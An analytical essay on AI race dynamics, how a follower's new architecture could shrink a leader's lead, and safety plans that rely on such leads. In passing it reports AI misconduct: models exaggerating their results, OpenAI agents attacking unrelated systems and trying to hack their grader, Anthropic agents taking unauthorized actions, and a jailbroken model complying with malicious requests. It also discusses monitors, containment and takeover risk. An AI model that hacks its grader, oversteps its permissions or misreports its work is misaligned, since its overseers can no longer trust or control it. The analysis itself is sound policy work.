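AI has so far been much better at carrying out research than at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test similar to the task of finding a new design. Epoch chose self-distillation policy optimization, a recent training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It asked leading models that had never seen the method to invent something equally good, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and the models' reports exaggerated their success.

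This was a single method, and the models had far less compute than a leading company could give them. Their weakness at inventing is still encouraging for lagging developers, because the next architecture may depend on an idea that a person anywhere could have. But that weakness may not last long. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Anthropic's models lead its internal research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

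Much also depends on how many experiments each side runs on unfamiliar designs. Suppose the leaders have 80 percent of all research compute and use 5 percent of it on new architectures, while everyone else has 20 percent and uses 30 percent of that on new architectures. The leaders then devote 4 percent of all research compute to the search, and the others devote 6 percent. If the chance of success depended only on compute, there would be a 60 percent chance that someone outside the leading companies found the new design first. But if there were thirty outsiders of equal size, each would have only a 2 percent chance. The leaders could also become more likely than the outsiders to find it first by raising their share from 5 to 10 percent.

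Leaders made the last two important changes. Google invented the transformer, and OpenAI first trained models to reason at length. Leaders are also the most likely to find any design whose advantages appear only in very large models. Outsiders have a better chance with a design that already works well in small experiments, as the transformer did. An outsider that found such a design first would still have to recognize its value and raise the money to train a large model before a leader copied the idea.

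### How AI compares with other industries

Some of the conditions that helped followers in telecoms, displays, solar panels and electric cars also exist in AI:

| What helped followers elsewhere | Is it true of AI in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| The old technology improved too slowly to stay ahead | No, the leaders' progress has sped up |
| Followers could buy or hire the necessary knowledge | Partly, since researchers change jobs but leaders publish less |
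| Someone would pay for years of losses | Yes, several start-ups without a product have raised about $1 billion |
| Early versions had customers | For some designs, such as fast diffusion models |
| Other companies adopted the same technology | This matters less, because users can switch to a model with a different architecture |
| The new technology devalued what had kept followers out | Only if it needed much less compute or different chips |

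Leading AI companies also have less reason to protect their old products than carmakers had. A carmaker that sold an electric car often lost the sale of a more profitable conventional one. An AI company replaces its models every few months, and its customers expect it to. Google did have search advertising to protect when chatbots appeared, but it recovered within about two years.

Most of the designs now under development would leave a leading AI developer with much to learn but most of its advantages intact, like the Korean display makers when they moved from LCDs to OLED screens. For a lagging developer to get the kind of opportunity that electric cars gave new carmakers, large amounts of today's compute would have to become as unimportant as skill in making engines is for electric cars.

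## Safety plans that depend on a lead

Developers and researchers have proposed several ways to use a lead for safety. Some require one company to be a few months ahead of its rivals, and others require the United States to be a year or more ahead of China. Few would make a company slow down for long while a rival was close behind, as is usually the case among the leading American developers.

### Anthropic's conditional promise to wait

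Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay AI development and deployment if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that it had contained the risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

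A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, compute and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year at double speed would fit in two years of progress, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which puts the company at about this threshold.

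The condition about competitors is much harder to meet. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). These companies also keep their strongest models private for a time, so Anthropic could be ahead without clear evidence of it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition holds.

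If the promise did take effect, how long it lasted would depend on what Anthropic considered a significant lead, and the policy gives no number. In the earlier example, a follower needs 11 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If Anthropic were that leader and considered a lead of under three months insignificant, it could resume after eight months, whether or not it had made its model safe.

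From 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to putting adequate safeguards in place before training or deploying dangerous models, whatever other companies did. It dropped this commitment because it feared that a careful company might pause while others carried on. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

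This is a reasonable worry, but the new promise is weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic kept some checks. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers are already creating, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve. If it has strong evidence that every rival near the threshold has good safety measures, it promises to match them or delay until it can. In April 2026 it added that it might pause even where none of these commitments required it.

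### Greenblatt's plans for leads of different lengths

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts safety plans by how much political will they need. With less political will, there is less time for safety work:

- Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years.
- Plan B relies on the US government to secure a lead of one to three years.
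- Plan C relies on a leading company to use its own lead of two to nine months.
- Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that otherwise does little about the risk.

Plan E is for a world in which almost nobody is making an effort and the first task is to create political will. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These estimates are personal judgments. Extra time for safety work explains only part of the difference, because a government willing to secure three years for safety would probably also insist on better security and more careful testing.

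In Plan C, the company would spend its few months getting AI systems ready to take over the safety research, a step Greenblatt calls a handoff. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, six months would be enough for five years of work at the old speed. But the company would have to trust the AI with research into whether AI can be trusted, with little time to check the results. Greenblatt expects the handoff to be "janky", or rough and improvised.

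A company that lost its lead halfway through Plan C would have to hand over before it was ready or let a less careful rival go first. It would also have to decide when to stop, because stopping too early would use up its lead on studying models much weaker than the dangerous ones, while the dangerous models would already exist if it stopped too late. Greenblatt still recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and managers of AI companies especially important.

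### A lead of one or two years over China

In his influential 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States would need a comfortable lead over China so that it could give up part of that lead to get safety right. He thought a two-month lead would leave no margin for this, while a two-year lead could determine whether the safety work succeeded. He also wanted AI companies to tighten their security drastically, because a rival that stole their methods would erase the lead.

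Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a similar argument and sets a target lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic expects AI capable of transforming the economy to arrive by 2028. In its preferred scenario, China does not match the American models of that year until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic thinks this delay would give democracies time to set rules for AI and the United States more influence over AI safety in China.

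Anthropic would lengthen the lead mainly by slowing China down. It wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centers, and restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. It also wants action against Chinese developers that train on the outputs of American models. All these measures would help Anthropic's own business.

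In the paper's second scenario, these efforts fail and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Companies in both countries feel more pressure to release products without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. It cites a count in which only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

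These figures are a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they don't show that a longer American lead would make American companies more careful. Anthropic does not promise in the paper to slow down once the United States is two years ahead, and in the paper's good scenario the lead is still growing. Even with China far behind, Anthropic would still be competing closely with OpenAI and Google. A national lead gives a company time for safety only if its domestic rivals slow down too.

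The target is also well beyond the present lead. CAISI put the gap at about eight months in May 2026, and the AI Futures Project estimated four to eight. Anthropic expects the gap to grow because of compute, citing an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Yet two months after the paper appeared, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on general tests, though not in cybersecurity.

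Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is a calendar lag, so the time China would need to catch up with a paused United States could be longer. Bauschard (2026), responding to Amodei in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead refers to, how large it must be and how long it must last. Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Anthropic thinks such an advantage would encourage cooperation, but a government that feared falling permanently behind might race harder.

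### Amodei's plan to slow down together

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow the American leaders as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and a group of OpenAI agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over computers across the internet.

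The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination may be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

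Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second step would let American companies slow down without losing ground to one another, but it would shrink the country's lead over China. That lead is probably shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain, so the United States would have to lengthen it, for example through export controls, or persuade China to slow down too.

The second essay, from November 30, proposes legislation to enforce a slower pace. Amodei rejects a complete pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first and believes companies can build it safely. He suggests requiring a company that trains a much more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop later ones. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei is open to limits on the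 compute companies use for AI research. But he prefers rules that block training and deployment until safeguards are ready, because they reward companies for making their systems safer.

### The six-week delay of November 2026

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was too slow.

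Some news reports described this as a six-week delay of a release, including Johnson's and the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Anthropic had also held back releases, but for other reasons. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a further pause in the summer. The four measures cost Anthropic different things:

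| What Anthropic delayed in 2026 | Why | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Some higher-risk training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Its AI agents had taken unauthorized actions | Other training and research |
| General release of new models | Its filters against misuse were too weak | Use the models in its own research |
| Full internal use of one new model | It wanted better monitoring and controls | Test the model and use it in limited ways |
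| Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment | Run experiments and improve existing models |

A company that delays a release loses revenue, but it may not lose any of its technical lead. Its private lead could even grow, because its researchers can keep working with the model while followers have no outputs to copy. Delaying pretraining holds back the next model, but the company can use the wait to find better training methods.

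In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay would probably push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate also seems to leave out Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work, which Nolan reports had already moved dozens of technical employees and was moving more than 100 others.

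Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. This sounds like a smaller step than its other new commitment but could matter more. Lifland estimates that waiting 14 days each time throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. The delays accumulate because each new model that speeds up research also brings forward the next one.

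Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even a generous estimate of the time gained far too small. If six more generations of models came before AI escaped control, and nothing progressed during the 14-day wait for each, the world would gain 84 days. Lifland's figures are lower because, in practice, people and older models keep working during each wait. Häggström argues that a company that thinks it might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

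Lifland welcomes the measures but thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it would be almost half of a three-month lead. But if Lifland is roughly right about the effect on capabilities, Anthropic has given up much less than that. Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss either, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. The outside evaluators now working inside the company are better placed than the public to answer this.

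### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter instead promises to help a competitor in a close race. OpenAI feared that such a race would leave no time for safety precautions in the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

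This plan depends on the rival's lead instead of OpenAI's own. If OpenAI joined the leader, the leader would have one fewer competitor and more staff and compute. It could then spend more time on safety, provided no third developer was close behind.

OpenAI kept the Charter on its website for years, but the clause has had no visible effect on its behavior. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and its models ranked first at the end of 2026. If OpenAI accepted that forecast and considered Anthropic a suitable partner, the two-year condition would arguably already be met. Yet the companies are still competing. Under the Charter, OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and works out the details case by case, so it could decline to help without openly breaking its promise.

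### Does seeking a lead make AI safer?

A company that wants a lead it can use for safety work later may have to move faster now. Its rivals then speed up too, which may leave everyone less time to prepare for dangerous AI. The argument over this became heated in late 2026, after Scott Alexander published "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that a company building dangerous AI should stop at once and that its employees should resign and warn the public.

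Alexander wants to keep open an option much like Greenblatt's Plan C. The companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead as they could, then agree among themselves to pause just before AI became extremely dangerous. They would work on safety until the less careful companies had almost caught up, then release the result.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that this is equivalent to an openly nationalist race. In both cases, people who believe they are the good side speed up to have room to do good later, and their opponents can reason the same way. Buterin prefers strategies that would still make the world better if everyone used them, a principle he says he learned from Alexander's earlier essays.

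Alexander replied that he would most like all companies and governments to agree to pause, and that his second choice was a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. Pace (2026) quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, also defends seeking a lead, arguing that careful companies need one to take expensive precautions, such as closer monitoring during training. In Decker's view, if they stopped now, the trailing companies would catch up and take more risks. The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views in it are independent.

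Much of the disagreement comes down to how strongly rivals react. In another comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley suggests that Anthropic might expect things to go well 80 percent of the time if it builds advanced AI quickly, and 60 percent if a competitor does. Suppose that staying in the race gives Anthropic an even chance of getting there first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then:

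(0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 60%) = 70%

If Anthropic dropped out, the chance would be 60 percent, so staying in looks better by ten points. But if its presence made everyone hurry and lowered both chances by ten points, the advantage would disappear. If the effect were larger, the company would make the world more dangerous by competing, even if it were more careful than anyone else. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and a company that wants to compete has an obvious reason to choose ones that favor competing.

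Amodei gives another reason to be at the front, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A leading company can show that responsible practices are compatible with success, and its competitors will copy them. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

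But Amodei says the strategy of setting standards also works to some extent for a company in second place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026) uses this concession against him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that by competing for the lead, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its own safety standards are far too low.

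The evidence that leaders set standards is thin. After Anthropic invited outside evaluators to work inside the company, a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry, but other pressures may have led to the recommendation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a training pause earlier in 2026, after OpenAI. Both companies were responding to problems with their own agents, so Anthropic was not necessarily copying OpenAI.

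A company could also test whether its rivals would follow a pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its capability research, move those researchers to alignment and products, and resume if others don't join. The company would lose part of its lead but would not have to leave the race for good. Deciding when the attempt has failed would be difficult, because rivals may give ambiguous signals and the company has a commercial reason to interpret them as refusals. Irving points out that companies rarely act on evidence like this.

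Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the opposite presumption to Alexander's, that people building something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. On this view, a lead that might be useful later is not a good enough reason, because the company creates the danger now and may never make its planned sacrifice.

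The objection to racing applies most strongly to plans that require a larger lead than anyone has. A company that already has a lead can use it to slow down for safety work without speeding anyone up. Better security against theft can also lengthen its lead without making the company develop AI faster. Export controls work in a similar way, although they may also push China to try harder. Alexander's plan is riskier because it depends on companies accelerating first and stopping later, when their models will be far more valuable.

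### What each plan assumes

| Plan | Whose lead | How long | If the lead disappears | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic's | "Significant", with no number | The promise to delay ends | Anthropic can tell how close its rivals are |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | The United States' | 1–3 years | Less time for safety work | The government can secure the lead and will use it for safety |
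| Greenblatt's Plan C | A leading company's | 2–9 months | A hurried handoff, or a rival goes first | AI can do years of safety research in months |
| Anthropic's *2028* | The United States' and its allies' | 12–24 months | More pressure to skip precautions | Limits on chips and copying hold China back, and American companies use the time well |
| Amodei's pacing plan | American companies', over China | Enough for an extra year or two | Slowing down without China becomes harder to justify | American companies slow down together |
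| Anthropic's 2026 pretraining delay | Anthropic's | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic has less influence over standards | Six weeks is enough to improve security and alignment |
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful rival's | Rival probably within 2 years of AGI | OpenAI has no reason to step aside | OpenAI will recognize such a rival and help it |

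## How a sudden shift would affect those plans

A leader that had counted on a year or more for safety work might have only a few months if a follower found a much better architecture. Some of the leader's safety research might not apply to the new architecture, and a closer race could make every developer less careful. International agreements rely less on one developer's lead, but most proposed agreements work by tracking or limiting chips, so a method that needed fewer chips would weaken them.

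### Gan's scenario

The earlier examples of catch-up time used invented numbers. Gan also works through a fuller scenario. He measures capability on a scale where 0 means AI can do all the engineering work in AI research and 1 means it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind, at about −0.06.

As before, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Gan set the speed of each so that the follower would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped advancing, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate. With these settings, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. The follower's own research speeds up because its compute doubles every six months and better models help with the work.

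In another case, the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing. If the leader pauses, the follower catches up in 4.4 months. The leader took six months to cover the same ground because it had fewer chips at the time. This gives the paused leader much less time, because the follower's progress does not slow as the gap closes.

These figures are illustrative, and the value of a pause is just as uncertain. In Gan's scenario, if the leader pauses for 12 months while safety research continues, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 80 percent to 29 percent. This assumes that the first country to reach 1 can then end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the chance falls only from 99 percent to 94 percent.

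### Adding an architectural shift

Gan does not consider a change of architecture. The calculations below add one, and they are not Gan's. They take the gap and research speeds from Gan's scenario but keep the speeds constant, so that the simple formula applies:

catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

The gap (G) is 0.0585. Each month, the follower's own research adds 0.0016 (a) and diffusion closes 10.63% of the gap (d = 0.1063). Without a shift, the follower catches up in about 15 months. This is longer than Gan's 12 months because the follower's research is assumed here not to speed up.

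A new architecture could make the follower's best model better at once, which would close part of the gap, or it could make the follower's later research more productive. In the earlier example, the leader needed two months to notice the follower approaching and one month to restart. Subtracting the same three months from the catch-up time gives the safety lead:

| Effect of the new architecture | Catch-up time | Safety lead |
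|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 12 months |
| Halves the gap | 10 months | 7 months |
| Makes the follower's own research 5 times as fast | 5 months | 2 months |
| Makes the follower's own research 10 times as fast | 3 months | 3 days |

If research were five times as fast, the leader would barely have two months, the bottom of Greenblatt's range for Plan C, and if it were ten times as fast, the leader would have no time for a pause.

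In Gan's scenario, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so making research five times as fast takes 25 times as much compute, and making it ten times as fast takes 100 times as much. If a more efficient method helps as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute, the rare tenfold gain in efficiency that Amodei described would make research only about three times as fast, and the follower would catch up in seven and a half months. By the same rule, the transformer would have made research almost nine times as fast, since Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it was about 77 times as efficient as the older design in the largest models of 2017.

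Slowing down instead of stopping would not solve the problem. In Gan's scenario, the leader can stay ahead while using less than 1 percent of its compute for capability research, because the follower's own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at full speed. If the follower's research became five times as fast, the leader would need about 21 percent. If it became ten times as fast, the leader would need 86 percent. The leader uses only 50 percent at full speed, so the follower would overtake it even if the leader had never slowed down.

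Switching might also hurt the follower, because much of what it copies from the leader concerns transformers and may be useless for a very different design. If the diffusion of knowledge from the leader stopped completely, the follower's own research would have to become about two and a half times as fast just to keep the catch-up time at 15 months.

Gan's scenario also leaves out the possibility that the leader copies the new method. The leader has more chips, so it would probably retake the lead if it did. But it would have to end its pause to do so, and it would lose the time it had planned to spend on safety.

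### Would the leader know?

Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build one as capable. Evidence about rivals' current products cannot rule out that one of them is privately developing a new architecture. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, so clear evidence would be hardest to get in a close race.

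The same paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence. If each had a 0.5 percent chance of finding a decisive new method in the coming year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.995^72, or about 30 percent. Most of those projects were probably too small to matter, so the real figure could be much lower. But a company that took the possibility seriously might never have clear evidence of a lead, in which case its promise to delay would never apply. A company that didn't want to wait could give the same reason, and outsiders would find it hard to disprove.

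A leader that had already paused could make the opposite mistake and be slow to notice the new design. It would probably watch the follower's scores on familiar tests, where a new design may do badly until its developer trains a large version. The two months allowed for noticing in the calculation above may therefore be too short. If noticing took four months, the leader's safety lead over a follower whose research was five times as fast would be less than two weeks.

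### Safety research on the old design

In Gan's scenario, everything researchers learn about safety applies to all later models. If S is the stock of safety knowledge, the danger at a given level of capability is proportional to e^−S. A year of safety research at the normal rate raises S by about 1.03, which cuts the danger to 36 percent of what it would have been.

If a new architecture instead makes half of that knowledge useless, the danger falls only to 60 percent. After two years of research, the danger would be 13 percent with all the knowledge and 36 percent with half of it, almost three times what the developer had planned for. A leader that has worked longer on the safety of one design can lose more when the design changes.

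How much would carry over depends on the safety method and the new design:

| Safety method | What it relies on | What a new architecture could change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's written reasoning | The model reasons in words | The new system may reason in numbers that people can't read |
| Testing a model before release | The model stays the same afterwards | The new system may keep learning |
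| Tracing ideas inside the network | Knowledge of how transformers store information | Researchers may need new tools |
| Limiting what a system can reach and watching what it does | Secure computers and reliable monitors | Less, unless the system is much better at escaping |

Written reasoning is especially vulnerable because developers have a reason to give it up. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to a proposal by the AI Futures Project, notes that many researchers consider readable reasoning helpful for safety. But a model that could reason without putting every step into words might be more capable. Each company therefore has an incentive to research such designs, since it assumes a rival will if it doesn't.

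Safety research can also fail to carry over when the design stays the same. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that it is often hard to tell whether results from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. A new architecture would add to this uncertainty, but it would not necessarily be worse for safety. The transparency plan mentions designs that might both learn from less data and be easier to understand. A leader that adopted such a design could have a lower safety tax, but it would need time to find that out.

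### Caution in a closer race

A shift could also change how much risk developers are willing to take. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) in which several teams race to build transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus its safety level wins.

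If everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leader's choice is:

safety level = lead / enmity (but no more than 1)

Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a safe rival, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If the leader chose more safety than the formula gives, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. If a new architecture halves the lead to 0.2 and the leader's values stay the same, its safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent.

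Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities, since a team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied the same problem for countries and, according to Gan, asked how the risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive winning is. A shift would probably affect both, because countries would know less about where they stood and might expect more from getting the new technology first.

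Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, consider companies competing to stay ahead in a race with no finish line. They note that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is larger. They also expect being first to matter more if AI capabilities jump suddenly. A follower's breakthrough could therefore both shrink the lead and raise the value of being first.

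Some weak experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player moved one step by choosing Safe or one and a half steps by choosing Unsafe. Unsafe also earned more money immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

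Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people played more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent instead of 60 percent, and whether people who generally disliked risk made safer choices. They found no significant effect of either. They then looked for other patterns. In their fullest analysis, when the players were level, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80 percent. When both players had just played safe, being one step further ahead lowered those odds by about a quarter.

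The effect of being ahead was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out players' first choices. It also disappeared among players who had just played unsafe. The results suggest that a lead may help a careful developer stay careful but does little to change a reckless one. But the players were volunteers playing for small sums, not companies or governments.

### A longer lead, better security and earlier warning

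If a shift can erase much of a lead, one response is to build a longer one. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending the American lead over China, both to buy time for managing risks and to strengthen the United States in negotiations. Better security against copying can also lengthen the catch-up time. Using the same simple formula, these measures would have very different effects once the follower had a new architecture:

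| Leader's preparation | Catch-up time without a shift | With the follower's research 5 times as fast | With the follower's research 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 5.4 months | 3.1 months |
| Twice the capability gap | 20 months | 8.8 months | 5.4 months |
| Half the diffusion | 20 months | 6.2 months | 3.3 months |

Without a shift, halving diffusion adds about five months, or about three in Gan's fuller version. If a shift makes the follower's research five times as fast, halving diffusion adds less than one month, because the follower depends much less on copying. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less valuable algorithms to steal. A shift that made the follower less dependent on copying would shrink this benefit too.

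A larger capability gap would still be useful after a shift. But a leader can usually double its gap only by moving faster, which could make the race more dangerous in the meantime. Limiting the follower's chips would help if the new method still needed many chips.

Watching research on alternatives would cost much less. A government laboratory or a leading company could train small versions of each new design at several sizes and measure how quickly it improved with more compute. This is how Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM networks grew with scale. If a design did worse than the transformer at small sizes but improved faster with more compute, the tests would give some warning before anyone built a large version.

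Such tests would work only for designs that someone had published or agreed to share. They could also speed up the shift they were meant to detect, because a leader would probably want to use a promising design, and a rival that learned of the results might start building it too. A laboratory that found such a design would therefore have to decide whom to tell.

Developers could also spend more on safety work that does not depend on the transformer, such as containment and monitoring. This work may be less effective on today's models than methods designed for them. Suppose a specialized method removes 60 percent of the danger from transformers and none after a shift, while a general method removes 40 percent in either case. If the chance of a shift is p, the specialized method removes 60 × (1 − p) percent on average, which is less than the general method's 40 percent when p is more than one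 third. Even at a lower p, a developer might want some of each, because a shift that left it with no working protection could be disastrous.

Rules can also apply to more than one design. One option AI Futures Project proposes for regulating American companies is to limit each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, as estimated by independent assessors inside the company. This limit would cover any architecture, whereas a rule requiring readable reasoning might make no sense for a system that did not reason in words. But assessors would have little experience with a new design, so their estimates would be least reliable just after a shift.

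### AI 2040: Plan A

An agreement between the leading countries could remove the need for anyone to stay ahead. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario for such an agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the scenario's main aims as slowing research, making AI laboratories more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and stop developing stronger AI for about six months while they set up inspections. They then allow progress under a shared limit on capabilities, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI as capable as top human experts and use it for alignment research. They don't allow superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Without the agreement, the AI Futures Project would expect superintelligence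 in 2030.

Neither country has to trust the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. They can find most existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centers, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The countries would move these chips to data centers that both could inspect. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

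Plan A would also make almost all AI research public, apart from model weights and some training data. This would reveal most work on new architectures long before anyone used them in a large system. It would also weaken the incentive to invent them, because a company would have to share any new method with its competitors at once. A company worried that a rival might build a model that reasons without words, for example, could see whether anyone was seriously trying, and would not need to start a similar project just in case.

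Openness also means that a new method would reach anyone running a secret project. The transparency plan gives rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak to such projects under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Almost all research is public | 67% |
| Researchers work inside secure sites, and auditors publish edited reports | 47% |
| Researchers cannot leave the secure sites or send information out | 14% |

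A new architecture might leak more easily than these averages suggest, since a researcher can memorize the main idea of a design but not a huge collection of training data. The AI Futures Project still prefers openness, because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. It would reduce the danger from leaks by slowing the search for new algorithms and relying mostly on additional chips for progress. It also wants companies to look for methods that work only at large scale, which would be of little use to a small secret project.

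Gan's paper includes a test of whether two countries would keep an agreement like this. In an example with invented payoffs, each country gets 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from secretly breaking the agreement if the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. The faster a cheater can catch up, the more monitoring the countries need to have a 32 percent chance of timely detection.

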